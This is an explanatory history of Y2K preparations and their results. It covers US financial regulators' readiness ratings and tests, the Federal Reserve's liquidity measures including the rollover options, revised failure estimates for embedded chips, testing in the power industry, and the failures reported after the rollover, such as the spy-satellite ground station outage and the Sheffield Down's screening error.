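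At the end of March 1999, 96.8% of the 10,379 insured banks and savings associations had the top rating for Year 2000 readiness, "satisfactory", and 24 had the lowest. The regulators' joint council, the FFIEC, put the satisfactory share at 99% on 30 June. By mid-September it was 99.7%, according to the OCC's *Federal Regulators Report to Nation on Y2K Progress Made by Banks, Thrifts* (1999), and examiners had visited every institution at least twice.

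The FDIC put increasing pressure on banks that fell behind. It usually began by having the directors pass a formal resolution to fix the problem. It could then demand a written agreement or a corrective plan, and finally issue a cease-and-desist order. By the end of March it had completed 552 such actions, only ten of them cease-and-desist orders, and 488 of the institutions involved had since earned a satisfactory rating. Some would no doubt have caught up anyway as 2000 approached. From April the FDIC generally went straight to a formal plan or order. The regulators also got First Data, a large processor of card payments, to agree to finish testing the last of its six merchant systems by 30 June (the Federal Reserve Board's *Financial Agencies, First Data Agree on Y2K Readiness Deadlines* (1999)).

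Some in Congress doubted the ratings. At a U.S. House of Representatives hearing before the June deadline, one speaker complained of "the elusive definition of satisfactory itself". Representative John LaFalce believed that examiners within the same agency applied the word differently, according to American Banker's *Testing Lag Causes Slight Drop In Year-2000 Readiness Grades*. Compliance Action's *Oops! Y2K Snafu* (1999) reported that the FDIC's own Inspector General had found that the agency's examinations did not adequately assess readiness. Tanoue gave Congress a milder account, saying that the Inspector General considered the programme effective overall and had suggested improvements. She had an obvious interest in that account, but the FDIC did tighten its instructions to examiners on 6 April. The spring ratings mostly measured progress against a plan. The September figure was stronger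 evidence because the regulators said that these institutions had finished both repairs and tests.

The SEC relied more on firms' own reports and punished firms that did not file them. It brought cases against 37 brokers and nine transfer agents (the companies that record who owns a security), and filing improved in the next round. It also stopped making rules that would require major reprogramming between June 1999 and March 2000, so programmers could concentrate on the repairs.

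The SEC's most drastic proposal was to make brokers stop trading if they still had a serious Y2K problem after 31 August 1999, unless they could show that they would fix it by 15 October. The October deadline left 11 weeks before the new year to move customers' accounts to a healthy firm. A regulator can hardly close a business over a future fault without knowing when the fault will take effect.

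### Trading in January 2000, nine months early

The Securities Industry Association, the brokers' trade body, held a trial run in the summer of 1998 with 29 firms and 12 exchanges. John Panchery, who managed the project, told LLRX that anyone who said everything had gone well would "need an asterisk", because the firms had run into internal glitches.

Almost 400 brokerage firms, mutual funds and service companies joined the exchanges and clearing agencies for the full test, which ran over six weekends in March and April 1999. They set their clocks forward and traded as if it were 29, 30 and 31 December 1999 and then Monday, 3 January 2000. The last two weekends simulated 4 January, for mutual funds, and 22 January, when stock options expired. Firms followed scripts that took each trade from order to payment, often with a "buddy firm" on the other side, and then compared their results with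 the expected results in the scripts.

Of almost 260,000 expected results, more than 97% came out right. The SEC counted 6,868 that did not, mostly because of typing mistakes and other causes unrelated to dates. Only four Y2K faults appeared, affecting roughly 50 results (0.02%). In some cases a report showed the year 1900, according to ESJ's *Word from the Street* (1999). Firms fixed all four faults promptly, and none occurred on the simulated 3 January.

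The test cost more than $100 million, according to an SEC press release (1999). That was over $25 million for each Y2K fault it found, poor value as a way of finding errors. But firms had to get their most important systems ready before taking part, so the test gave about 350 large brokers a deadline nine months before the real one. It also gave each of them evidence about the others' readiness, though this did not cover smaller brokers, which tested only their own connections.

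In the securities industry, the SEC let the exchanges and other self-regulating bodies require their members to test and report, whereas suppliers in other industries could refuse to say how their repairs were going, and many did. The clearing house for government securities made its members finish testing their connections by the end of February 1999. The brokers' association NASD required clearing firms to test with the smaller brokers that used them. In these tests, a firm could watch its partner's system handle a trade dated 2000, which was much better evidence of readiness than a letter from the partner's lawyers.

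### Tests across borders

Testing every connection separately would have taken too long. Large custodian banks, which hold securities for investors, use local banks as subcustodians in each foreign market. If 20 custodians all used the same 30 subcustodians, they would need 600 tests to cover every pair. According to IPE, a group called Custody 2000 let one custodian's standard test with a subcustodian count for all the other custodians, so 30 tests would be enough in this example. Because the custodians had to trust tests run by others, the group planned to have an outside firm audit the results.

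SWIFT made testing mandatory for its customers between August 1998 and July 1999, but by January 1999 only 23% had connected to the test system and 2% had sent the required confirmations. On 12 and 13 June 1999, the New York Clearing House ran a worldwide test of 34 payment systems, including SWIFT, in some 20 jurisdictions (Hong Kong Monetary Authority, *Participation of the Hong Kong Banking Sector in Year 2000 Global Payments*, 1999). Banks sent each other payments dated 3 and 4 January 2000, the first two business days of the year (IT World Canada, *Banks emerge unscathed from Y2K test*).

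No supervisor had authority over all these institutions. GAO found that regulators in France, Germany, Japan, Korea and the United Kingdom were checking their banks, but generally less thoroughly than American regulators. Large banks, investment firms and insurers founded the Global 2000 Coordinating Group in March 1998 to find weak points in the world's financial system and press for repairs. One source told The Independent that the banks had found they were all asking the same questions and wanted to share the cost. By January 1999 the group had participants from 244 institutions and associations in 53 countries. It published testing advice and a standard questionnaire so that firms could compare answers.

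The group also spent months assessing how prepared each country was, and planned to publish the results to shame the laggards. Shortly before publication, it decided to show them to officials in each country and to the United Nations instead. So many countries, mostly developing ones, had done badly that regulators feared investors would pull their money out, according to American Banker's *Y2K Survey Raises Fears About Poor Countries*. The decision was probably sensible, since capital flight could have harmed a country long before any computer failed. But it denied outside investors the best available information about which countries were at risk.

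Joint tests of this kind do not need a known date. The SIA's successor, SIFMA, still tests each year whether the industry could keep working in an emergency. About 100 securities firms and over 80 exchanges and service providers took part in the October 2024 test, according to SIFMA's *Industry-Wide Business Continuity Test Archives*.

### Extra cash and a lender of last resort

Even a bank with perfect computers could run out of cash if enough depositors emptied their accounts in the same week. The Fed therefore stockpiled extra currency, while officials kept telling people they would not need it. Fed governor Edward Kelley said in September 1999 that the most sensible thing to do with money was to leave it where it was. The chairman of the credit unions' regulator said he had given his mother the same advice. Kelley may have been less sure than he sounded. In a March 2000 speech, *Learning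 from Experience*, he called Y2K a "non-event" and said he had fully expected to be giving a very different talk (Kelley, 2000).

Banks and credit unions drew about $80 billion in cash from the Fed in the last quarter of 1999, compared with $23 billion a year earlier, according to Banker & Tradesman's *Federal Reserve Reports Just One Year 2000 Glitch*. Some of the increase may have had causes other than Y2K. In the first days of January, armoured trucks queued at the Reserve Banks to return the surplus, and Fed officials saw little evidence of large withdrawals over the weekend (American Banker's *Fed Recalls Extra Y2K Cash* (2000)).

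A bank could also run short of cash if other lenders stopped lending to it. On 20 July 1999 the Federal Reserve Board (1999) set up a special lending facility, open to banks and other deposit-taking institutions from 1 October 1999 to 7 April 2000. Borrowers had to provide collateral and pay 1.5 percentage points more than the Fed's target for overnight loans between banks. Unlike the Fed's ordinary borrowers at the time, they did not have to show that they had tried to borrow elsewhere.

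The Fed had asked for comments on the plan and received 93, all but three supportive. About 70% wanted a lower interest rate, but the Fed kept the penalty rate so that banks would still arrange private credit first. The draft excluded institutions with too little capital. Some commenters warned that excluding a bank might frighten its depositors, so the Fed let its regional Reserve Banks decide whether such institutions could borrow. Borrowing peaked at only $1.2 billion, on 30 December.

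### Options on a single week

The facility did not lend to the securities dealers that trade directly with the Fed and keep the government bond market going. *The Federal Reserve's contingency financing plan for the century date change* (Drossos and Hilton, 2000) reports that many market participants had decided to trade less around the rollover. Each was being careful, but if they all withdrew together, a small shock could cause the disruption they feared. Peter Fisher of the New York Fed called this the risk of a "self-fulfilling prophecy".

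Interest rates showed that lenders were worried about the rollover to 2000. On 28 September 1999, banks in London charged each other 0.13 percentage points more for a three-month loan than for a one-month loan. The next day the gap was 0.68 points, because a new three-month loan would now fall due around the rollover. Sundaresan and Wang found only small movements in the gap between six-month and three-month rates at the end of September in 1996, 1997 and 1998.

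The Fed responded by selling options. For a small fee, a dealer bought the right to borrow $50 million overnight from the New York Fed, against collateral, at 1.5 percentage points above the target rate. Each option covered one of three periods: 23–29 December, 30 December–5 January, or 6–12 January. Since 1991, the overnight rate that dealers paid had never risen more than 1.45 points above the target, even at the end of a year, so the options would be useful only in a worse squeeze than any in that period.

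The Fed sold options on $481 billion of credit in seven auctions and collected $6 million in fees, according to the Yale Program on Financial Stability's *United States: Y2K Standby Financing Facility*. The auctions for the rollover week went as follows, with prices in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). Ten basis points on a $50 million overnight loan come to about $139.

| Auction, 1999 | Bids ($ billion) | Sold ($ billion) | Price (basis points) | Volatility ratio |
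|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 October | 115.7 | 18.1 | 10 | 2.49 |
| 27 October | 146.9 | 25.0 | 15 | 2.62 |
| 3 November | 135.8 | 50.0 | 16 | 2.19 |
| 10 November | 85.8 | 50.0 | 8 | 2.31 |
| 17 November | 83.0 | 30.0 | 8 | 2.53 |
| 23 November | 51.1 | 25.0 | 4 | 2.01 |
| 1 December | 53.0 | 25.0 | 2 | 1.70 |

Sundaresan and Wang calculated the last column from the option prices. An option's price implies how much its buyers expect interest rates to swing, and this expected swing is called implied volatility. They divided the implied volatility for the rollover week by that for the week before. Overnight rates have historically swung 2.03 times as much around the end of a quarter as at other times, so a ratio near 2.03 suggests ordinary year-end worry and a higher one suggests some extra fear of Y2K. The ratio was above 2.03 in the first five auctions and below it in the last two. They considered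 this an indication of a Y2K premium but not solid evidence.

They then asked whether the options had affected the bond market. Investors accept a slightly lower yield on the newest Treasury notes than on similar older ones, because the newest are easier to sell in a hurry. The gap tends to widen when people fear a shortage of ready money. For each trading day from 4 January 1999 to 31 January 2000, Sundaresan and Wang modelled the gap as

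gap = usual influences + *b* × volatility ratio

The usual influences were the time until the next Treasury auction, the cost of short-term borrowing by companies, and the supply of new notes. These alone explained about 37% of the variation in the gap, and adding the ratio raised that to 66%. The estimate of *b* was 4.71 basis points, with a standard error of 0.58, so the fall in the ratio from 2.62 to 1.70 was associated with a narrowing of about 4.3 basis points. A second version, which replaced the ratio with a measure of how eagerly dealers bid, explained 70%. The result also held for five-year and ten-year notes separately and over longer periods.

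This is decent evidence that fear of the rollover fell and the bond market calmed at the same time, but weaker evidence that the options were the cause. The ratio could be measured on only seven days. Sundaresan and Wang drew straight lines between those days, and held the ratio constant before the first auction and after the last. Anything else that reassured dealers in late 1999, such as good news about repairs, would look much the same in their model. However, many dealers told the New York Fed that the options had eased their worries. The effect was confined to the market the options served. Large companies outside finance paid 0.32 percentage points more than the Treasury for one-month loans on 30 November, and 1.16 points more on 27 December.

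No dealer exercised an option. Fed officials had said in August that this would be a sign of success, since the purpose was to make dealers comfortable enough to keep trading. Because the date was known, the Fed had to promise emergency credit for only three weeks, and dealers could pay most for the week they feared most. Sundaresan and Wang noted that economic theory favours such contracts when a shortage would hit the whole market and its date is known in advance. In June 2009 the Fed sold similar options, on $12 billion, to cover the end of a quarter, another date known in advance.

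The special lending facility was easier to adapt to emergencies whose date isn't known in advance. In 2003 the Fed adopted similar terms for its permanent lending to banks, charging a penalty rate and no longer requiring banks to try other lenders first.

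## Embedded chips: a failure forecast that testing overturned

A bank could repair its software by editing it, but the owner of a pump or relay with an embedded chip often did not know what the chip's program did and could rarely change it. Owners knew exactly when a faulty chip would misread the date, but not which chips were faulty. The most serious Y2K forecasts depended on guesses about the number of faulty chips, and the best-known guess fell by a factor of at least 2,000 in the last year before the rollover.

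### Why chips caused the most alarm

In February 1999 the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem distinguished business systems, whose failure could make an organisation lose control of its money and orders, from embedded systems, whose failure could endanger health and safety. Owners had already found faults in medical devices, water and electricity controls, runway lighting and building security systems. An essay in The New York Review of Books that year estimated that such equipment contained about 50 billion chips worldwide. *Preparing for the Millennium*, a trade article for hospital staff, put the number of embedded systems at more than 70 billion and warned that 7–8% might fail.

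Faulty chips were hard to find. Manufacturers mass-produced chips without knowing where customers would put them, and one circuit board could hold 20 to 50 chips from several makers. Two devices with the same name, model number and year might contain different chips, so testing one did not show whether the other was faulty. The Senate special committee therefore thought that engineers would have to check every chip. Fixing a faulty chip often meant replacing it. CBS News reported in June 1998 that the chips in some of the utilities' relays and monitoring equipment could not be reprogrammed.

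Senator Bennett opened the committee's first hearing that month by holding up a circuit board with nine visible chips and saying that every one was at risk. He estimated that 2% to 5% of chips would fail, according to the transcript, *Utilities and the National Power Grid* (Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, 1998). Christopher Dodd, the vice-chairman, said he would not want to be in an aeroplane, a lift or a hospital at the rollover.

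### From 2% to 0.001%

In its final report, in February 2000, the Senate special committee wrote that projections in late 1998 and early 1999 had put the failure rate of embedded chips at 2–3%, while an analysis of tests in the last quarter of 1999 predicted 0.001%. For 50 billion chips, the first rate means 1 to 1.5 billion failures and the second means 500,000.

The committee named no study for either figure. The range Bennett gave in June 1998 is a likely ancestor of the 2–3%, but he attributed it only to "the estimates that we have". Gartner's forecasts offer a better clue to what people were counting. Before the rollover, according to Tech Monitor, Gartner's research director Andy Kyte divided embedded systems into three groups:

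- **Microcontrollers**, the simple chips in washing machines and door chimes, made up more than 80% of all silicon devices. He put their chance of failure at one in 100,000.
- **Microprocessors** were programmable and more complex. Of those mounted beside a real-time clock, a component that keeps the date and time, 7% would misbehave temporarily and 2% persistently. With only an indirect link to such a clock, fewer than 0.25% would fail.
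- **Large embedded systems**, such as those that run petrochemical plants and telephone exchanges, were the most worrying. At least 35% would process some data wrongly by the end of 2001.

One in 100,000 is 0.001%, the same as the committee's final figure, and 2% is the bottom of its early range. This may be a coincidence, or the early figure may have described processors with clocks and the late one chips in general. In that case, part of the fall came from a change in what people were counting. Kyte's numbers never supported a 2% failure rate for all chips. Among a million devices, 800,000 microcontrollers would produce eight failures. Even if each of the other 200,000 were a processor with a clock beside it, which is far too many, 4,000 would fail persistently, or 0.4% of the million. Adding the temporary faults brings the total to 1.8%.

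In one of Bennett's examples, the failure rate depends heavily on the denominator. An oil company had checked a refinery with 90 systems that used microprocessors and found detailed documentation for 70 of them. Twelve of the 70 contained date-dependent chips, and four of those twelve failed a Y2K test. The failure rate was 33% of date-dependent systems, or 6% of documented systems. If each documented system had a single board of 20 chips, it was roughly 0.3% of chips. None of these percentages measures the danger very well because, according to the story Bennett had read, any one of the four faults would have shut the refinery down.

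People also disagreed about what a failure was. Kyte counted any persistent error in processing. The 1–2% figure in The New York Review of Books referred to devices with an internal calendar that might produce errors. Many of these devices would presumably have kept working with the wrong date.

### Why so few chips needed the date

Much equipment measures time without a calendar. A car signals that it is due for a service after a set distance or number of running hours, and aircraft systems mostly count accumulated operating time. As The New York Review of Books pointed out, a video recorder that flashes 12:00 has no way to determine the real date. J. Greg Hanson, who led the US Air Force's Y2K programme, later told CIO that many embedded systems kept working because the clock on a computer chip does not run on calendar time.

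In *The Y2K scare*, the economist Quiggin (2004) also argued that even a brief loss of power, such as during a battery change, resets the date in this kind of equipment. If the equipment needed the right date to work, it would fail at once, and its owners would have discovered the problem long before 2000. He also noted that when engineers cannot tolerate a failure, they build in independent backups and avoid relying on date calculations because these often go wrong.

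This argument is strong for typical equipment, but it has a gap. A machine restarted with its clock set to 1980 counts forward without trouble, but if a machine with two-digit years was running at the rollover, its date would jump back 99 years. Jeanne Sheldon, a testing expert at Microsoft, gave the example of an assembly line that calculates its speed from the number of items made and the time elapsed. If it works out the elapsed time from dates, the result turns negative and the line stops. Restarting the controls would fix this, which fits Quiggin's point that a reset machine works, but somebody would first have to realise what was wrong.

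Engineers also could not assume a device was safe just because it had no clock. EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, warned in a guide for engineers that systems with real-time clocks could pass dates to systems without them. The general argument gave good reason to expect a low failure rate, but engineers could not use it to tell which devices would fail.

### What the electricity industry found

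The committee started with electricity because every other industry needed it. Utilities cannot store power in large amounts, so operators must constantly match generation to demand, and a failure in one place can spread across a grid. Of ten large utilities that Bennett's staff surveyed in 1998, only two had finished assessing their automated systems.

In May 1998 the Department of Energy, which like Koskinen had no power to order repairs, asked the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), the body that sets the industry's operating standards, to coordinate the work. About 200 organisations that ran or monitored the main plants and transmission lines sent NERC monthly reports, and trade associations surveyed some 3,000 local distributors. NERC published the results without saying which company had given which answer. NERC's second report, which the Senate Committee on Environment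 and Public Works (1999) printed alongside a hearing, showed that by 30 November 1998 the industry had inventoried 96% of its mission-critical systems, assessed 82%, and repaired and tested 44%.

| Part of the industry | Repaired and tested | What the tests found |
|---|---|---|
| Coal, gas and other non-nuclear plants | 42% | Mostly wrong dates in records and on screens; a few faults that might have stopped a generator |
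| Nuclear plants | 31% | No fault that would have prevented a safe shutdown |
| Control centres | 48% | Mostly wrong dates in logs and displays |
| Substations and protective relays | 53% | At most companies, nothing that would interrupt power |
| Local distribution | 56% | Faulty software in some meters and fault recorders |

NERC counted equipment as "ready" if it was suitable for continued use, even if it handled some dates incorrectly. A relay that cut off a damaged line on time but printed the wrong year in its log could pass. This was sensible for maintaining the power supply, but it produces a lower failure rate than Kyte's standard.

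Older equipment was less at risk. Most equipment in local distribution was electromechanical and had no date, and most nuclear protection systems were analogue. The greatest risk was in modern power stations, where one digital control system managed the fuel, air, steam and turbine. In a few tests, engineers thought an unrepaired control system might have locked up and shut down the generator. In June 1998, Bennett had described a worse case at a plant in the Midwest. Engineers set the clock to 1 January 2000, and a safety system wrongly detected danger and stopped the generator. When they tried again three days later, a different part failed.

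The most demanding tests covered whole power stations. By late 1998, more than a dozen utilities had tested over 40 generating units while they were producing electricity, setting as many clocks as possible to the critical dates at once. No fully repaired unit shut down because of a Y2K fault. Some operators then left the clocks running ahead, while others set them back 28 years. AEP, a large power company, also tested the main control systems at nine of its plants without incident. But a trouble-free test of a repaired plant shows only that the repair worked, and doesn't show whether the plant needed it. The component tests are better evidence that the hazard was small, because few of the unrepaired parts had faults that could have stopped a generator.

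Companies replaced much less than the early forecasts had implied. Manufacturers supplied new chips for some relays and new software for meters and recorders. A few companies bought complete new control-centre systems, and some replaced their emissions monitoring equipment. Several upgraded clocks that took their time from GPS satellites, but this was to fix a separate fault. The GPS week count restarts every 1,024 weeks and was due to do so in August 1999.

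Outsiders were less confident than NERC. The Senate special committee thought the data up to October 1998 did not support the optimism of NERC's summary, since repair and testing were only 36% complete and a third of the firms had no written plan. GAO noted, from figures it had not checked, that nearly half of the main power organisations expected to miss the industry's target of June 1999. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, had planned to repair five plants with about 26% of its capacity during maintenance shutdowns in November and December 1999. After GAO objected, the Authority moved three of the shutdowns to June.

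These critics mostly measured how much work remained, while NERC was optimistic because the finished work had uncovered few problems. If few of the tested systems had serious faults, the unfinished work was less alarming, provided the untested systems were similar. They may not have been, since some of the delays were due to overstretched makers of digital control systems, the riskiest equipment. According to GAO, NERC still told utilities to plan for losing 10–15% of generation along with some communications, and it scheduled drills for April and September 1999.

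The remaining work did not change this conclusion. By August 1999 the power industry had repaired and tested over 99% of its systems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Power Systems Ready for Y2K*. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) received reports that none of the 103 operating reactors had a Y2K fault directly affecting its safety systems. In the chemical industry, Gerald Poje of the US Chemical Safety Board told the Senate in February 1999 that nobody had reported a chip or software fault that could cause a catastrophic accident by itself. He could not say what several simultaneous failures might do, and he knew little about smaller plants.

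### Whether people could have known sooner

The Senate special committee defended the spending by arguing that testimony and research from 1998 and early 1999 had made the risks of inaction look too serious for a smaller effort. That argument is convincing for mid-1998. The accounts of the refinery and the Midwestern power station were second-hand, but they described real equipment that would have stopped, and no one had yet collected enough results to show how unusual such equipment was.

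Quiggin, as part of his wider case against the Y2K spending, replied that the low risk could have been known earlier, from the way the equipment worked and from the lack of serious failures as 1999 went on. Some insiders knew or at least suspected this. Kyte was already telling companies that the threat from embedded systems was smaller than the press suggested, although he also urged them to start work immediately. Umpleby, who studied Y2K at George Washington University, wrote that the manager of a large British project expected only small effects but did not tell his worried superiors, because he needed their commitment to get changes made. One anecdote cannot show how common this was, but any project manager whose budget depended on the alarm had the same incentive to keep quiet.

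A few hundred well-chosen tests in 1998 could have cast serious doubt on the 2–3% figure. If 2% of chips were faulty, the chance of finding no fault in a random sample of 150 would be 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 5%. Showing that the true rate was as low as 0.001% would have taken far more testing, about 300,000 tests without a failure. A fair sample would have been hard to draw because the equipment varied so much. Companies were also reluctant to share results until the disclosure act of October 1998, after which NERC found that utilities and their suppliers exchanged information much more freely.

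NERC's results were public by January 1999, but the revised estimate for chips in general came from tests in the last quarter of the year. By then the electricity industry had finished almost all its work, and some companies were spending $100 million or more on it. A lower estimate in 1998 would probably have saved only some of that money, because engineers could not tell from an average failure rate which relay or control system was faulty. Testing every device that could stop a power station or a refinery was reasonable even at odds of failure of one in 100,000, but testing every meter was much harder to justify. NERC took roughly this position in its January report, advising distributors to test each digital device whose failure alone could cut off customers and to consider samples or manufacturers' certificates for the rest.

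## What failed on and after 1 January 2000

By the end of February 2000, the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem had reports of hundreds of computer failures since the rollover. Owners had fixed most of them quickly, and none had caused a serious disruption. The committee's list omits the failure that probably did the most harm to people, because nobody discovered it until May.

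### How officials watched the rollover

Everyone knew the hour of the rollover, so governments could have staff waiting. Nextgov's *Y2K chief warns of dormant date-change problems* (1999) reported that Koskinen's council had set up an Information Coordination Center (ICC) a few blocks from the White House and planned to staff it around the clock until mid-January. About 175 to 200 people worked there. The industry working groups that had tracked repairs now reported failures. FEMA, the federal disaster agency, had about 800 employees on duty. For the first time, emergency managers in every state were on duty at the same time, and in direct contact with FEMA, for the same expected hazard.

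The ICC rated each sector, such as power, finance or health care, green for normal operation, yellow for caution or red for significant disruption. Every sector started at green, and contributors reported only incidents that might change the rating. This kept the number of reports manageable, but a sector could stay green because nobody had reported its problems. The ICC had started late and had trouble with its reporting system during an exercise in December. Most of the civilian agencies that supplied its information were not used to reporting incidents as they happened.

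The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000) did similar work internationally, collecting status reports from 159 countries before and after the date change. It had opened in February 1999 under United Nations auspices, with World Bank funding. In its final report, on 16 February 2000, it found no serious disruption of critical services in any country or region. It also claimed some credit for its forecasts. Since September 1999 it had predicted few serious disruptions, if any, and no nuclear safety incidents, while warning about medical devices and government services. Both appear often among the failures that the Senate special committee collected.

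### What the failures harmed

The committee took its examples from public and private sources, including news services. It considered the sources reliable, but it could not verify each incident or firmly attribute it to Y2K. The table gives some of the clearer cases, with a few details from Thomas.

| What suffered | Failure | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Health payments | Transfers from Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, through one bank | $50 million, one day late |
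| Tax payments | Transfers through the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago | $700,000, one day late |
| Police | Dispatch computers of the Navajo Nation | Seven of eight servers down; staff worked by hand until 19 January |
| Aviation | Wind-shear alarms at several US airports | Just over two hours at the slowest site |
| Heating | A boiler pump in the Russian far east | 8,900 people without heat |
| Heating | Apartments in Pyeongchon, South Korea | About 900 families |
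| Shops | All systems at the chocolate maker Godiva, including its New York tills | Three hours |
| Court records | A court in Bari, Italy | 1999 data erased |
| Court records | A provincial court in South Korea | 170 people summoned to trial in January 1900 |

Most of the financial failures were delays or wrong amounts that people could correct afterward. Some small American shops charged customers twice because they had not installed a free upgrade to their card software. Thomas noted that the charge could repeat every day until the shop installed it. The failure of British card terminals in December 1999 probably cost more. Racal had made the terminals and the bank HSBC had supplied them to thousands of retailers, who claimed to have lost $5 million in sales. The retailers had an interest in a high figure, since they were reportedly threatening to sue.

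The committee's descriptions were not always consistent. Its summary referred to an "outage" at the Hong Kong Futures Exchange, but its detailed list mentioned only "improper calculations" in the exchange's system for pricing options. Such errors can cost traders money without closing the market. Deseret News repeated the description of an outage.

Medical devices failed in more than a dozen countries, though many only printed the wrong date. The more worrying reports included intensive care equipment that failed at a hospital in Kandy, Sri Lanka, and three dialysis machines that stopped in Egyptian hospitals but were quickly fixed. At an American veterans' hospital, a machine for processing tissue samples would not accept the year 2000 in automatic mode but worked when staff ran it by hand. A Japanese university's bone-density scanner miscalculated patients' ages, a dangerous kind of fault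 because the machine appears to work.

Emergency telephone lines also had trouble, but not always at midnight or because of a misread date. The 911 system in Charlotte, North Carolina, broke down on 29 December during Y2K testing. An upgrade caused problems for several hours in the Minneapolis system on 30 January.

Faults at nuclear plants received more attention than they deserved. On 1 January Koskinen listed five American plants with minor problems, according to UPI's *Major Y2K problems remain spotty, minor* (2000). The committee later counted seven, all with faults in systems unrelated to safety. Thomas's list of reported problems includes 15 reactor shutdowns in Spain, Ukraine, Japan and the United States. His count is hard to reconcile with the committee's entries for those countries, most of which describe faults in monitoring, data or management systems. Among these countries, the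 committee recorded lost output only in Ukraine, where generation was cut by 45%.

Several organizations caused failures while repairing their systems for 2000. Manatee County, Florida, sent 20,000 customers their utility bills a month late after changing its billing software. Ameritech's update to its telephone directory software put so many errors in Milwaukee's government listings that the company agreed to reprint the listings and deliver them by hand. A repair also caused the most serious American failure of the rollover.

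### The satellite ground station

A computer system at a ground station of the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, failed at midnight Greenwich Mean Time, or 7 p.m. on 31 December in Washington. *In One of Few Problems, Link to Spy Satellite Fails* (Myers, 2000) explained that many military systems keep Greenwich time. The satellites stayed under control and kept transmitting, but nobody on the ground could process what they sent. Officials refused to identify the system, though one indicated that it took images. Aviation Week's *Spying Blind* placed the fault at an image-processing facility at Fort Belvoir, Virginia.

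Deputy Defense Secretary John Hamre said the gap lasted two to three hours. But he also said, in the Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing* (2000) of 4 January, that a backup procedure was running by a quarter to midnight, which would allow for a gap of nearly five hours. The backup began at about half of normal capacity and reached about 90% as staff got better at using it. Engineers restored the normal system late on Sunday afternoon, almost two days after it failed.

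The repair itself was the immediate cause of the failure. In the *DoD News Briefing* of 13 January 2000, Department of Defense spokesman Kenneth Bacon said that engineers had tested each section of the Y2K fix separately but never together. One section turned out to be incompatible with another. A full test would have meant stopping the system, which Bacon compared to switching off a polio patient's artificial lung. Aviation Week's *Y2K Knocks Out* attributed the failure to a mixture of computers dating back to the 1970s. The two explanations are compatible, since old and mismatched machines would have made it harder to write a patch that worked on all of them. The unrepaired system might also have failed at midnight, so the patch was not necessarily worse than doing nothing.

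A reporter asked Bacon whether it would have been better to plan an outage for a full test, and he said he could not answer. He said the Pentagon had not shut the system down because officials expected the fix to work and, other things being equal, preferred to keep the system running. Hamre had pointed out that the backup used the same components as the main system and so could not replace it during a test. A full test would therefore have interrupted the service, but if other intelligence systems covered the gap as well as both men insisted, a planned interruption would have done little harm. Because the date was known in advance, the Pentagon could have scheduled the test for a quiet weekend in 1999. The actual interruption came while American forces were on alert for terrorist attacks.

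It is hard to judge from outside how much the failure mattered. Hamre called it a significant event with insignificant consequences, and Bacon quoted the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency as calling the effect "very, very marginal". Both were defending a department that had spent $3.6 billion on Y2K. Thomas's list is less flattering, recording only a trickle of data from five satellites for several days. Aviation Week's *Information lost after satellite system Y2K failure, Pentagon says* quoted Hamre as saying that some data was "lost forever". In *Blind Spy* (Randle, 2000), John Pike of the Federation of American Scientists said the loss would have been a real problem if there had been a major military crisis that weekend.

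Hamre had a good case for the preparations around the failure, because the right specialists were on duty, they diagnosed the fault quickly, and a backup was ready. The Senate special committee believed that extra staff and manual procedures had also limited failures in many other places. Organisations could sustain these measures because they needed them for only a few nights, but few could keep their best engineers on duty every night for years in case of a hazard with no fixed date.

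### Wrong screening results in Sheffield

From 4 January 2000, the PathLAN software at the Northern General Hospital in Sheffield, England, got pregnant women's ages wrong when estimating the chance that their babies had Down's syndrome. The software combined each woman's age with her weight, the length of the pregnancy and the hospital's analysis of her blood sample. Age matters a great deal in this calculation because the risk rises as women get older.

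The error continued until 24 May. *Down's test anguish for 154 women after error* (Herbert, 2000) reported that the laboratory tested about 4,000 women from nine hospitals during those 20 weeks, and that 154 women at high risk of a Down's syndrome pregnancy, mostly over 35, wrongly received low-risk results. One 32-year-old woman was told her risk was 1 in 570, which the hospital later revised to 1 in 150. Liability Risk and Insurance's *Down's syndrome risks* reported a larger correction for another woman, from 1 in 1,320 to 1 in 80.

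The program must have treated these women as younger than they were. If it had dropped a minus sign, as in IBM's example, a 35-year-old would have counted as 65 and received an alarming result, which staff would probably have questioned. A payroll program at Berlin's German Opera made an error that was easier to notice. It treated children born in 1995 as 95 years old and withheld a family subsidy from their parents, who had good reason to complain about the missing money, while a woman who got a reassuring letter from a hospital had no reason to question it.

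By the time the hospital found the error, the women were between 18 and 35 weeks pregnant. They had to decide late whether to have amniocentesis, a test of the fluid around the baby that can diagnose Down's syndrome but carries a small risk of miscarriage. Lindsey Davies, the region's public health director, commissioned an inquiry, and The Independent's *Millennium bug caused error in Down's screening* reported its findings the following year. Four women had given birth to babies with Down's syndrome, and two others had decided late to have abortions. Screening estimates the odds of Down's syndrome but can't diagnose it. Some of the four might have continued their pregnancies anyway, but the error denied them the chance to decide in time and with correct information.

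The hospital trust had at first implied that there would be less harm. It said that, nationally, 1.3 in 1,000 women in the high-risk group have a baby with Down's syndrome, a rate at which 154 women would most likely have had no such births. The figure was probably a mistake, since a risk of 1 in 150 is already five times higher.

The inquiry found that years of success had led to "a degree of overconfidence in the processes used and the software". Staff had noticed that the results looked odd but thought that a different mixture of women was coming through. That guess was reasonable in isolation, but the calculation depended on dates of birth and these were the first months of 2000, so there was reason to suspect a date error.

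Thomas credited the discovery of the error to a health visitor who noticed an unusual number of babies with Down's syndrome, while both newspaper reports credited a routine audit. The audit is more plausible because the laboratory tested women between the 14th and 18th weeks of pregnancy, so hardly any of those it had misinformed since January could have given birth by 24 May.

### The leap day and later

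Some programs did not recognise 29 February 2000, which gave technicians a second date to worry about. DVIDS's *Y2K* reported that the Pentagon had found almost as many leap-year faults as rollover faults in 18 months of tests. The official in charge of the tests still expected little trouble, because finding the faults had focused people on the problem.

Fewer people were watching for failures by the leap day, 29 February 2000. The Senate special committee published its final report and disbanded that day. The International Y2K Cooperation Center planned only an informal watch and was due to close the next day. Neither body's final report could therefore include failures from the leap day.

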